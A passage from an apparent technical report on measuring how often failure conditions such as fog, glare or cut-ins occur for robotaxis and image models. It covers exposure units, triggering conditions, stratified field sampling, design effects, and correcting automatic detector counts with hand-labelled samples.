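| Junction crossing | 1 (100%) |

If a report gave only the figure per scan, the situation would seem rare, even though a passenger encounters it ten times on a short trip.

Speed also affects the estimate, as with rain in the first section. If a car spends 1% of its driving hours in fog at half its usual speed, fog accounts for about 0.5% of its kilometres.

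The right unit for counting a condition is the one in which the test measured the conditional failure rate. If a robotaxi fails in 40% of foggy junction crossings, the matching exposure is the share of crossings that take place in fog. The share of hours with fog can replace it only if the car crosses as many junctions per hour in fog as in clear weather. For a model that rates street photographs, the natural unit is the image, and for a camera that counts people it might be a ten-minute interval. A single image is a poor unit for a moving car because it usually takes several errors in a row to cause a failure.

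Some conditions are events rather than states. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of sheets of ice on the roof of a lorry. An automated car may follow too closely because it can't see the ice, or swerve dangerously when the ice falls. The lorry may carry the ice for many kilometres, so that condition can be measured as a share of distance, but the fall takes only a moment and is better measured as a rate, such as falls per million kilometres.

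Broad exposure categories are not precise enough for these estimates. The vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 grades exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (almost certain to occur in a single drive). Each class differs from the next by a factor of ten, according to the review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025). Fog exposures of 0.1% and 0.5% could therefore fall into the same class, although the second would produce five times as many failures in fog.

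The definition should also state whose kilometres or crossings count. Salay and colleagues expect exposure to stay the same when a developer replaces the detection software, unless the car changes how it drives to suit the detector's weaknesses. Putze and colleagues argue that exposure can depend heavily on a system's own decisions, such as its choice of route. Both positions are reasonable, but the second is safer for a commercial fleet. A city may have sixty foggy mornings a year, but a fleet makes almost no crossings in dense fog if its operator parks the cars whenever visibility drops below 100 m.

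### Matching by appearance

When a perturbation has no physical parameter to convert, the tester can adjust the artificial effect until its results resemble photographs of the real condition. Tan did this for some of the 16 perturbation families in the study of street ratings, using 4,000 photographs that people had labelled for features such as weather, glare and windscreen reflections. Tan described each photograph with six statistics, including brightness, contrast, colour saturation and sharpness. Average saturation in the foggy photographs was 38% of its clear-weather value. Tan fitted the strength of the artificial fog so that its statistics matched those of the foggy photographs, which gave β = 0.95.

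If that value were per metre, it would mean a visibility of about 3 m, but the study gives no unit for depth, so β presumably refers to a relative scale. The matched condition is therefore "a photograph that a person would label as foggy", and a city can count such photographs by having people label a sample of its own images. But the fit represents average fog, so a system that fails only in the densest fog might pass every test at that strength. Multiplying its failure rate of zero by the share of foggy photographs would then predict no failures.

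The comparison also exposed faults in the perturbations. Tan's first version of rain added falling streaks, which made the images sharper, whereas real photographs in rain are softer than clear ones. Tan rebuilt the effect from overcast light, a wet road, haze and drops on the lens. Tan could not match glare, because the artificial version brightens the image, while photographs that people had labelled for glare are darker than clear ones. Every increase in strength therefore made the match worse. Windscreen reflections did not show up in the six statistics, so Tan could not fit them.

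Of the 57 levels, 33 are reported as matched to real conditions, but for most of these "matched" means plausible rather than measured. Tan reports fitting only fog and rain to labelled weather, and they account for three of the 33. Four more are resolutions within the range of typical image sizes from 2013 to 2023. Another 22 are simply the two mildest levels of eleven families, including glare and reflection, which Tan could not calibrate. The cut-off is also uneven, since it includes rain at twice its fitted strength but excludes fog at about twice its fitted strength.

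Tan gave the sixteen families equal weight when averaging the change in scores to compare models, and did not report how common each condition is in the collection. Like the average robustness scores in the first section, the result therefore can't predict the average shift across a city's own images.

### Triggering conditions and driving situations

Road-vehicle engineers have another name for failure conditions. ISO 21448 is a safety standard for hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as when a working camera can't see through fog. It defines a *triggering condition* as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues explain that the standard uses the term "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that effect. Most findings from a single perturbed run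 belong in that class. The standard's predecessor used the term "triggering events", and Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) note in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that it did not specify how to carry out the perception tests.

Fog is usually only part of a triggering condition. When a system overlooks an object, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis method built on the standard, includes in the condition both the object and the weather or unusual appearance that helped to hide it. Counting every foggy crossing a robotaxi reaches would overstate how often "pedestrian on the crossing in fog" occurs, because some of those crossings have no pedestrian on them.

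The standard's terms can be confusing. In the standard, *occurrence* is the probability of meeting a triggering condition, which corresponds to P(c) in the formula for the total failure rate, while *exposure* means being in a scenario where the hazard could injure someone. Putze and colleagues found that the standard doesn't formally define occurrence and that several other definitions are circular, so a safety report should state explicitly what was counted.

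Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the standard does require engineers to account for statistical dependence between the scenario and the triggering condition. Suppose 0.5% of junction crossings happen in fog and children are waiting at 10% of crossings. Multiplying the two gives 0.05% of crossings with both. But if fog tends to coincide with the walk to school, children may be waiting at 40% of the foggy crossings, and the true figure would then be 0.2%.

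Salay and colleagues offer a practical way to organise such counts. They separate driving situations in which a wrong action by the car could cause a crash from *perception-only conditions*, which make errors more likely but don't restrict how the car is driving. A stopped vehicle ahead belongs to the situation, and poor light is a perception-only condition. For each situation, the rate of dangerous perception errors is:

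P(error | situation) = Σ P(error | situation, condition) × P(condition | situation)

Multiplying this by P(situation) gives the overall frequency. The Volkswagen's failures in glare fit the scheme well because the bend and the parked cars form the situation, and glare is the perception-only condition. An analyst can count such bends on a map and measure glare separately. If glare is independent of the situation, the analyst can use one figure for glare in every situation. Salay and colleagues consider lighting independent of junction crossings, but they don't consider rain that reduces visibility independent of slippery roads.

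Their case study also shows that a condition can be easy to count without being a failure condition. They expected crowded scenes to cause more missed vehicles and defined a crowd as more than 10 objects within 40 m of the car. Crowds made up 3.5% of the test frames from KITTI, a set of street recordings from Karlsruhe. The formula needs the share among frames with a car ahead, which was about 4.3% (67 of 1,546), although the difference from 3.5% may be due to chance.

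The detector missed the car ahead in 4.5% of the crowded frames and 5.2% of the others, so the expected effect did not appear. Yet crowds account for almost 90% of the upper limit that Salay and colleagues calculate for dangerous errors in this situation, because the test included only 67 crowded frames. With so small a sample, the miss rate could be as high as 11%, and the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with that rate. A larger test might justify removing crowds from the list.

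### Conditions without a physical scale

A police officer waving traffic through a red light is a condition with no severity level or unit of measurement. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues leave to future work the triggering conditions that existing standards can't express in numbers. An image filter can't easily produce this condition either, so an AI system's failure rate under it has to be measured using staged encounters or recordings of real ones.

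A written yes-or-no rule can replace the threshold. One such rule is "A person in police or traffic-warden uniform stands within 20 m of the junction and gives at least one hand signal to vehicles while the robotaxi approaches," which also covers place and duration. The rule also has to settle borderline cases in advance, such as a road worker with a stop sign or an officer who watches while the traffic lights work normally. The robotaxi's required response is a good guide to which cases to include. The road worker belongs in the definition if the robotaxi must obey the worker too and the same weakness would make it fail.

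Small changes in wording can change the count considerably. In a side experiment, Tan asked a vision-language model whether the street had physically changed in each of 172 pairs of photographs. With a plain description of the task, the model labeled 97.7% of pairs as changed. This fell to 76.7% when the instructions excluded differences in weather and season and asked only for substantial rebuilding. Human annotators, who marked only substantial redevelopment, had found it in 14.0%. Some of the disagreement came from real but minor changes, such as fresh graffiti and a new stop sign.

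Before anyone counts a whole city, two people should apply the rule independently to the same recordings. Overall agreement is misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose they watch 1,000 clips, both mark an officer in the same six, and each marks four more that the other does not. They agree on 99.2% of the clips, but on only 6 of the 14 in which either of them saw an officer. The exposure could be 0.6% or 1.4%, and watching more clips under the same rule would not show which is right.

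## Measuring exposure by field sampling

Once a failure condition is defined in a way that can be counted, a city can measure how often it occurs by observing randomly chosen streets at randomly chosen times. The city can do this before a robotaxi service starts, when there are no logs from the deployed system yet. The main risk is that many of the observations come from a few places or days, because such a sample contains much less information than its size suggests.

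### Drawing the sample

The surveyor first defines the population, which is all the places and times the result should describe. Suppose a robotaxi service will cover 500 junctions for 18 hours a day. If a street-hour is one hour at one junction, the population is 500 × 18 × 365, or about 3.3 million street-hours a year.

Researchers sample streets from a map and dates from a calendar. A street missing from the map cannot be sampled, so an old map would leave out a new housing estate however large the sample was.

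The robotaxi's exposure is a share of crossings, so the list also needs an estimate of how many crossings the fleet will make in each street-hour, perhaps from planned routes or existing taxi trips. A street-hour with ten expected crossings is then ten times as likely to be selected as a street-hour with one. Without this weighting, a quiet suburb at 5 a.m. would count as much as the main station at rush hour.

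Next, the surveyor divides the list into *strata*, groups that probably differ in how often the condition occurs. District, hour and season are natural choices for fog. Sampling each stratum separately ensures that winter mornings by the river are included, and lets the surveyor take more observations there than their small share of traffic would justify.

A computer then draws street-hours at random within each stratum. Observers shouldn't swap an awkward visit for an easier one. If fog keeps them home for half the foggy visits and the surveyor drops those visits from the data, the estimated exposure to fog falls by about half. During each visit, the observer records whether the condition is present at one randomly chosen minute, since fog can lift halfway through an hour.

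The estimated exposure to condition c is:

P̂(c) = Σ W_h × p̂_h, summed over all strata h

Here W_h is the stratum's share of expected crossings, and p̂_h is the share of its observations in which the condition was present. An invented survey of fog shows why the weights matter:

| Stratum | Share of crossings | Observations | Foggy | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, winter mornings | 2% | 400 | 20 (5%) | 0.10% |
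| Other districts, winter mornings | 10% | 400 | 4 (1%) | 0.10% |
| All other places and times | 88% | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 1,200 | 24 | 0.20% |

Dividing 24 by 1,200 would give an exposure of 2%, ten times too high, because a third of the observations come from the foggiest 2% of crossings. If the fleet makes a million crossings a year, each riverside observation represents 50 crossings and each observation in the last stratum represents 2,200. Multiplying by W_h is equivalent to weighting each observation by the inverse of its selection probability.

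If the observations are independent, the standard error is:

SE = √( Σ W_h² × p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / n_h )

where n_h is the number of observations in stratum h. In the example it is 0.054 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.09% to 0.31%. However, this interval is too narrow. The last stratum adds nothing to the standard error because nobody saw fog there, but 400 clear observations don't prove that fog never occurs in it.

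### When nobody sees the condition

If the true exposure is p, the chance of seeing no occurrence in n independent observations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If observers find no fog in 1,000 independent street-hours, the exposure could still be as high as 0.3%. In the example, 400 clear observations give an upper bound of 0.75% for the last stratum. Since that stratum contains 88% of crossings, it could raise the exposure by as much as 0.66 percentage points, more than three times the total exposure estimate. Reducing this possible increase to 0.1 points would take about 2,640 clear observations.

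A survey of a rare condition therefore shouldn't concentrate too heavily on the places where it is common. For a fixed number of observations, the standard error is smallest when each stratum's share is proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)). If the surveyor expects fog at 0.03% of crossings in the last stratum, and at the rates in the table elsewhere, this rule assigns about 620 of the 1,200 observations to the last stratum and fewer than 180 to the riverside.

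When the condition does appear, the estimate's precision depends mostly on the number of occurrences. With x independent occurrences, the 95% interval extends roughly 2/√x of the estimate in each direction, which is 40% for 25 occurrences. At an exposure of 0.1%, finding 25 occurrences takes about 25,000 observations in a simple random sample. Few cities will send people out that often, so surveys of rare conditions usually need instruments or existing data.

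### Observations that aren't independent

Twenty visits to one junction provide less information than one visit to each of twenty junctions, because a junction that is foggy once is more likely to be foggy again. The *design effect* measures this loss. With m observations per site and a correlation of ρ between observations at the same site, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 observations without a single occurrence can mean very different things:

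| Sites | Observations per site | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 20.8 | 48 | 6% |

In the robotaxi example from the first section, the car fails in 40% of foggy crossings, and light rain causes 200 failures per 100,000 crossings. If the upper bound on the share of foggy crossings is 0.3%, fog causes at most about 120 failures per 100,000 crossings, so the operator can be fairly confident that rain is the bigger problem. With 50 sites, fog could cause as many as 560, and the operator can't tell which problem is bigger.

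Staying longer at the same sites hardly lowers the upper bound. With 50 sites and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.2 = 250 however many observations the surveyor collects, so the upper bound can't fall below 1.2%. The surveyor has to take the correlation from a pilot study or a nearby sensor, because a sample without any fog contains no information about how fog clusters. Since the bounds depend on this assumed value, the surveyor should repeat the calculation with a higher one.

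Observations made on the same day are also correlated. A single foggy morning can affect hundreds of junctions, so observing 1,000 junctions over ten mornings may reveal little more about how often fog occurs than observing one junction each morning. The random draw should spread visits over as many days as possible, preferably across more than one winter.

Tan's study of street photographs shows that even a small shared error can matter. It includes 435 locations, across five US cities, where annotators had found no substantial redevelopment. A vision-language model scored 4,648 pairs of Google Street View images taken there on consecutive visits. Street View cars photograph a city in campaigns, so many streets share capture months. Changes in score had a correlation of 0.06 between locations photographed in the same two campaigns and 0.00 between locations from different campaigns.

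By the same formula, even a correlation as small as 0.06 means that the locations photographed in one pair of campaigns, however many there are, provide no more information than about 17 independent locations (1/0.06). For scores of how green a street looks, the correlation was 0.26 and the limit is about four. Tan attributes this correlation to the leaves, because each campaign photographs all of its streets either when the trees are in leaf or when they are bare.

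Tan expresses the same limit as a standard error of at least 0.2 points for a district's average change in score, which makes changes smaller than about 0.6 points impossible to detect. Redevelopment typically changes a score by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Comparing redeveloped streets with unchanged streets from the same campaigns cancels the shared error. A fog survey measures a level rather than a difference, so it can't use this comparison and has to cover more days.

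The panel also illustrates the problem of unknown selection probabilities. Its locations come from CityPulse, a collection of street photographs with no stated method for choosing the buildings. Two in five of its series contain a substantial redevelopment, probably far more than in the cities as a whole. Weighting cannot correct that figure, because nobody knows how likely each street was to be included.

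This affects any alarm based on the scores. Of the 10% of intervals between visits that had the largest score changes, about 20% contained a redevelopment, compared with about 8% of all intervals. If the citywide share were 1% and the model distinguished intervals with and without a redevelopment equally well, only about 3% of the flagged intervals would contain one.

### What each source of observations misses

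Other data sources can supply many more observations than people on foot, but researchers have less control over which places and times enter the sample.

| Source | Useful for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Conditions that need judgement, such as a police officer directing traffic | Most hours of the year, especially if observers avoid nights and bad weather |
| Roadside sensors | Every hour at one location, including short episodes | Streets without a sensor |
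| Weather records | Differences between seasons and years | Local fog, glare, dirty lenses and traffic |
| Instrumented vehicles | Traffic situations along whole trips | Streets and hours in which the participants don't drive |

Roadside sensors are most useful when the surveyor picks their locations at random. A city that relies on existing traffic cameras will sample busy junctions, and probably those with a history of crashes. Surveyors can also combine sources, using a short series of street measurements to correct a long weather record, as in the previous section's example of the airport and the junction.

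Archived street photographs are cheap, but they show a street only at the moments when the camera passed. Tan cites earlier work that found Street View matched on-the-ground inspections less closely for small features and for things that change within a week, such as litter. Adjacent photographs may also have been taken months or years apart.

*Naturalistic driving studies* record ordinary people's own trips in vehicles fitted with cameras and other sensors. The largest is the SHRP 2 study, which covered more than 3,500 participants and about 34 million miles at six US locations from 2010 to 2013. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) used its data to find out how often drivers turn at junctions.

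The study drew about 32,000 segments of driving at random and labelled them from video. Turns at junctions made up 754 of these, or 2.3%. If the segments were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2.2% to 2.5%. The true interval is probably a little wider because there are about nine segments per driver. The segments cover only driving above 5 mph, so the result is a share of moving time and leaves out waiting at traffic lights.

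Crash records would have given a much higher estimate of exposure. Turns at junctions account for 19.4% of the crashes in SHRP 2 and 27.3% of the vehicles in non-fatal crashes reported to US police. Using the police figure as the exposure would overstate it by a factor of about 12, because turning is more dangerous than most driving. Crash databases show the conditions in which human drivers fail but, like stress tests, don't measure how often drivers encounter those conditions.

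Ali and colleagues also searched the continuous recordings with an algorithm and found more than 2.1 million turns, or about one every 16 miles. An algorithm can search far more data than people can label. But its results depend on how it defines a turn (here, at a junction of at least three road segments), so someone has to compare a sample of its detections with the video.

The participants in such studies are volunteers who drive their own cars. Ali and colleagues weighted crash rates to account for differences between the SHRP 2 drivers and the national population. But weighting by age or sex can't add trips that nobody in the study made, and a robotaxi may operate on Saturday nights outside bars where few of the participants drove.

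Participants also drop out. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) uses data from i-DREAMS, a European study of 250 drivers and 49,651 trips. In Belgium, only 39 of the 52 participants took part consistently in all four phases. Their trips averaged 21 minutes, compared with 39 minutes in the full dataset, so exposure per trip measured in Belgium might not apply elsewhere.

From its second phase onward, i-DREAMS intervened in real time when a driver crossed a safety threshold. These interventions may well reduce how often drivers follow the car ahead too closely, so an exposure estimate for close following should use only the phase without them. They don't affect estimates of how often it rains.

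### Counting traffic situations with StreetWise

StreetWise, a method from the Dutch research organisation TNO, turns driving recordings into frequencies of traffic situations. It counts *scenarios*, such as a cut-in, in which another vehicle changes lane and ends up directly in front of the recording car. de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe the full process, which runs from data collection to monitoring a system in service. The part that measures exposure has four steps:

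1. Vehicles record the position, speed and type of the road users around them. Satellite positions and timestamps link each recording to a map and to weather databases.
2. Software labels basic activities, such as braking or changing lane, with a start and an end time.
3. The software searches for combinations of labels that define a scenario. de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, point out that different scenarios can share the same labels, so each activity needs to be identified only once.
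4. The analyst counts the scenarios and calculates the expected number per hour of driving.

Multiplying this rate by the scenario's average duration gives the share of driving time it occupies, which *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) also accepts as a measure of exposure. A scenario that occurs once an hour and lasts 36 seconds takes up 1% of driving time. If the stress test measured failures per encounter, the rate needs no conversion.

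Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos (2023), in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, report StreetWise counts of cut-ins on motorways:

| Dataset | Distance | Cut-ins | Cut-ins per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | More than 110,000 km | 6,316 | About 5.7 |
| Netherlands | About 35,000 km | 2,195 | 6.3 |
| Germany | About 2,500 km | 161 | 6.4 |

Treating the cut-ins as independent gives a 95% interval of 6.0 to 6.5 per 100 km for the Netherlands and 5.5 to 7.5 for Germany, so there is no clear difference in frequency. The most common time gap between the cars at a cut-in was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany, but Op den Camp and colleagues consider the German sample too small for firm conclusions. Estimating how often an event happens takes fewer observations than describing all its variants. These figures come from motorways, so city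 junctions will need their own counts.

StreetWise can work with sensors that only face forward, but these may miss road users approaching from the side at a junction. Roadside cameras and drones cover the whole junction, and the software can treat each vehicle in view, in turn, as the recording car. This produces thousands of observations in a few hours, but they all come from one site and often from the same weather, so the design effect can be very large.

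The StreetWise report also warns against simply pooling data from different sources. Suppose 10 of 100 hours of ordinary driving are rainy, and the team then records another 50 hours in rain. Rain would make up 60 of the 150 pooled hours, or 40%, although the ordinary driving suggests 10%. The extra hours are still useful for studying how traffic behaves in rain, but only the original 100 should be used to estimate how common rain is.

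Likewise, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, assume that the data match the automated system's operational design domain. They also offer a way to estimate how often extreme versions of a scenario occur, even if the sample contains few or none of them. They choose a high threshold, fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the values above it, and calculate:

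rate of extreme cases = scenarios per hour × share above the threshold × share of those beyond the extreme value, according to the curve

In an invented example, a car meets six cut-ins an hour, and in 5% of them the other car is more than 5 m/s slower, which gives 0.3 cases an hour. If the speed differences above 5 m/s follow an exponential distribution with a mean excess of 1.5 m/s, a difference of more than 11 m/s occurs about once in 180 hours. With a somewhat heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.2 and the same scale), it occurs about once in 63 hours. An analyst usually can't tell from a small sample which distribution is right, and so should report both figures.

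The StreetWise report allows expert judgement as part of the estimate for very rare conditions, but the data can still limit what an expert may plausibly claim. If a condition never occurs in 1,000 independent hours of driving, a claimed rate of more than about three per 1,000 hours conflicts with the evidence.

### Deciding when there is enough data

The acceptable width of the interval determines the sample size needed for an exposure estimate. A sample of that size may not cover the full variety of a situation, for example both gentle and hard braking. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) developed a measure of this coverage. They estimate the probability distribution of the observed values by placing a small bell curve on each observation and averaging the curves. They then estimate the expected squared error between this result and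 the true distribution, added up over all possible values. A lower figure means more complete data.

They applied the measure to about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving by 20 people, leaving out full stops. Three numbers described each event: average deceleration, change in speed and final speed. The target was an error of 0.003, and the amount of data needed depended heavily on one assumption:

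| Assumption | Error after n events | Events needed | Driving time at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration is independent of the two speeds | 0.017 × n^(−0.26) | About 800 | 17 hours |
| All three may be related | 0.019 × n^(−0.18) | About 28,000 | 600 hours |

The same 60 hours are therefore more than enough under one assumption and a tenth of what is needed under the other. De Gelder and colleagues consider independence reasonable because the correlation between deceleration and the two speeds is fairly low. But a low correlation doesn't rule out a relationship in extreme cases, such as hard braking from high speed, which often matter most for safety.

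The target error is also a judgement. From their experience with this dataset, de Gelder and colleagues suggest 0.01 for studying normal driving and about 0.001 for unusual cases. If the curves in the table continued to hold, reaching 0.001 would take about 54,000 braking events assuming independence and almost 13 million without that assumption. The second figure extends the curve thousands of times beyond the data, so it can't be used for planning, but it suggests that collecting more ordinary driving is a poor way to study rare braking.

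The formula treats the events as independent, although each driver contributed about 140 of them. If events from the same driver had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect for an average would be about 15, and the 2,800 events would provide as much information as fewer than 200 independent ones. Recruiting more drivers would then improve precision more than recording the same 20 for longer.

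The error can also be low when types of situation are missing from the data. De Gelder and colleagues compare this problem to estimating how many species live in a forest from the animals seen so far, and leave it to later work. The StreetWise report notes that a type of scenario may appear for the first time even after millions of kilometres.

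## Measuring exposure from system logs

A deployed fleet produces far more observations than any survey. A robotaxi's logs usually contain sensor data, the software's outputs, the car's position and any human interventions. They cover the routes and hours the service runs, so a busy junction automatically counts for more than a quiet one, whereas a surveyor has to estimate those weights in advance.

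Logs measure exposure only indirectly. People can't review a million junction crossings, so software has to find the foggy ones, and it makes mistakes. The logs also omit streets the fleet avoided and crossings the car didn't save. Hand-labelling a sample of crossings is enough to correct for the software's mistakes, but filling the gaps usually takes data from outside the logs.

### Correcting the detector's count

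Suppose the operator wants the share of junction crossings with visibility below 100 m. The work has five steps:

1. Fix the period, the unit and the definition of the condition before looking at any results.
2. Run an automatic fog detector on every crossing in the period.
3. Draw a random subsample and have people label it without seeing the detector's output.
4. Use the labels to correct the detector's count.
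5. Report the corrected share with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the detector.

The correction needs two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of foggy crossings that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of fog-free crossings that it leaves unflagged. The flagged crossings are a mixture of real fog and false alarms:

apparent share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

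Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that epidemiologists use to correct disease counts for errors in the test:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.99 and 2% of crossings flagged, the true share of foggy crossings is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. In 100,000 crossings, the detector flags 2,000, of which about 1,010 are foggy and 990 are false alarms. It misses another 110 or so foggy crossings. The raw count is nearly double the true count of about 1,120, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of clear crossings.

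The result depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if 2% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.12% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.27% |
| 0.90 | 0.995 | 1.68% |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.56% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0% |

When a condition such as fog is rare, nearly all crossings are clear, so even a small increase in the false-alarm rate adds many false alarms. Labelling effort should therefore go into checking clear crossings rather than collecting examples of fog.

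For a common condition, correcting for detector errors may hardly change the estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, found that its detector flagged 26.1% of add-ons. Correcting for the detector's sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2% gives 26.5%, because missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A fog detector with the same error rates would be useless here, because it would flag almost 6% of clear crossings.

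If the flagged share is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. For fog, such a zero would mean only that the detector can't distinguish the true share from false alarms.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50 has a denominator of 0.10, so a one-percentage-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the result.

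### The uncertainty of the corrected share

People have to estimate the error rates from a limited number of labels. If J is the denominator of the correction, the variance of the corrected share π is approximately:

Var(π) ≈ [Var(apparent share) + (1 − π)² × Var(specificity) + π² × Var(sensitivity)] / J²

Suppose the specificity of 0.99 comes from 1,000 labelled clear crossings. Even if the other two quantities were known exactly, the 95% interval for the true share of foggy crossings would be about 0.4% to 1.8%. In the robotaxi example from the first section, the car fails in 40% of foggy crossings, so fog would cause between about 180 and 720 failures per 100,000 crossings. Light rain causes 200, so 1,000 labels are not quite enough to show which condition causes more failures.

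*Agent Skills in the Wild* leaves out the first variance term, the sampling error of the flagged share. That is reasonable if the detector has scanned everything the estimate describes. But a year of logs is only a sample of the conditions the service will face, and a mild winter could make the estimated fog share too low however well the detector works.

Very small labelled samples can leave the corrected estimate too uncertain to be useful. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a comparison of two sets of language-model answers. The measured difference fell from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but with 48 labelled answers per set, the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. A common mistake is to treat sensitivity as exactly 100% when the labelled sample contains no missed cases. The true figure could be lower, and the paper's interval allows for that.

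The size of the labelled sample can shift the estimate. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) fitted statistical models to COVID-19 test data and varied the number of samples used to estimate specificity. Using fewer samples lowered the estimate of prevalence when specificity was close to 1 and raised it when specificity was lower. An analyst who uses such a model should try several assumptions and report how much the result changes.

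*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* computes its interval by resampling. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculates the flagged share, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applies the correction. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. It draws whole papers rather than individual comments because comments on the same paper are related. A fleet operator should likewise draw whole days, because one foggy morning affects many crossings (the design effect from the previous section).

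The error rates must be measured in the same unit as the flagged share. A detector that catches 90% of foggy mornings may flag only 60% of foggy crossings, because one correct flag is enough to count a morning as caught. The error rates must also come from similar data. Using a specificity that the supplier measured in another city in daylight means assuming that street lamps and wet lenses don't cause extra false alarms.

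Human labels also contain errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the rarity of an event biased people's labels, and combining answers from more labellers did not always fix the bias. Asking people for probabilities and adjusting them using items with known answers reduced it. For fog, the operator could mix in clips from junctions where a visibility meter was running and use those as the items with known answers.

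The correction can raise or lower an estimate. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied it to 2,977 UK police incident logs that a language model had searched for signs of vulnerability. The correction lowered most estimates because the model flagged vulnerability too often, but it raised the estimated share of incidents with strong evidence of mental ill health. The intervals for the rarer categories stayed wide.

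### Labelling flagged and unflagged crossings at different rates

If 1.1% of all crossings are foggy, a random subsample of 2,500 would contain only about 28 foggy ones, giving an interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.5% for the estimated share.

*Two-phase sampling* gets more from the same 2,500 labels. The detector first divides all crossings into flagged and unflagged. The analyst then labels a random sample from each group at a known rate and multiplies each foggy crossing by the number of crossings it represents. An invented example continues the one above:

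| Group | Crossings | Labelled | Foggy in the sample | Weight | Estimated foggy crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 253 | 4 | 1,012 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 49 | 98 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,500 | 255 | | 1,110 (1.1%) |

The interval is now about 1.0% to 1.4%, half as wide as before. This method doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, because the labels come directly from the crossings being counted.

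Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where finding two foggy crossings in 2,000 is compatible with about 10 to 350 missed ones. If the analyst had skipped this group to save work, the estimate would have been about 1.0%, with no sign that any foggy crossings were missing.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used a similar design to estimate how many Texas crash reports from 2017 to 2025 mention a pregnant person, a detail that no US state crash database records in a separate field. They searched 5,018,079 police narratives for word patterns and flagged 6,840. They then ran all the flagged narratives through a model that assigns probabilities to answers to fixed questions about a text, which confirmed 5,333. To estimate how many mentions the search had missed, they also ran the model on a random 499,306 of the unflagged narratives, about a tenth.

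People then classified a sample of the cases without seeing the model's answers. The corrected estimate was 5,467 crashes (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577), or about 1.1 per 1,000 crashes. The correction was small because the search missed little and the model was almost always right, with a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity that rounds to 1.000.

Because these cases are so rare, even a low false-alarm rate could distort the estimate. If a model wrongly confirmed one in 10,000 of the unflagged narratives it read, it would add about 50 false finds to the sample and 500 to the total. A person should therefore check every apparent find in the unflagged group.

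A related method starts from an ordinary random sample and uses the detector to adjust it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a version called PPI++:

estimate = share in labelled sample + λ × (share flagged in the whole log − share flagged in labelled sample)

Suppose 1.1% of the labelled crossings are foggy, and the detector flagged 2.3% of the labelled crossings but only 2.0% of the whole log. The labelled sample probably contains slightly too much fog by chance. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls from 1.1% to 0.95%. The analyst chooses λ to reduce the variance, so a poor detector has little influence on the result.

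### Choosing which records to label

Software researchers have developed methods for estimating how often a model is wrong on data from where it is deployed, when labels are expensive. The same methods can estimate exposure if the labels record whether the crossing is foggy instead of whether the model's answer is wrong.

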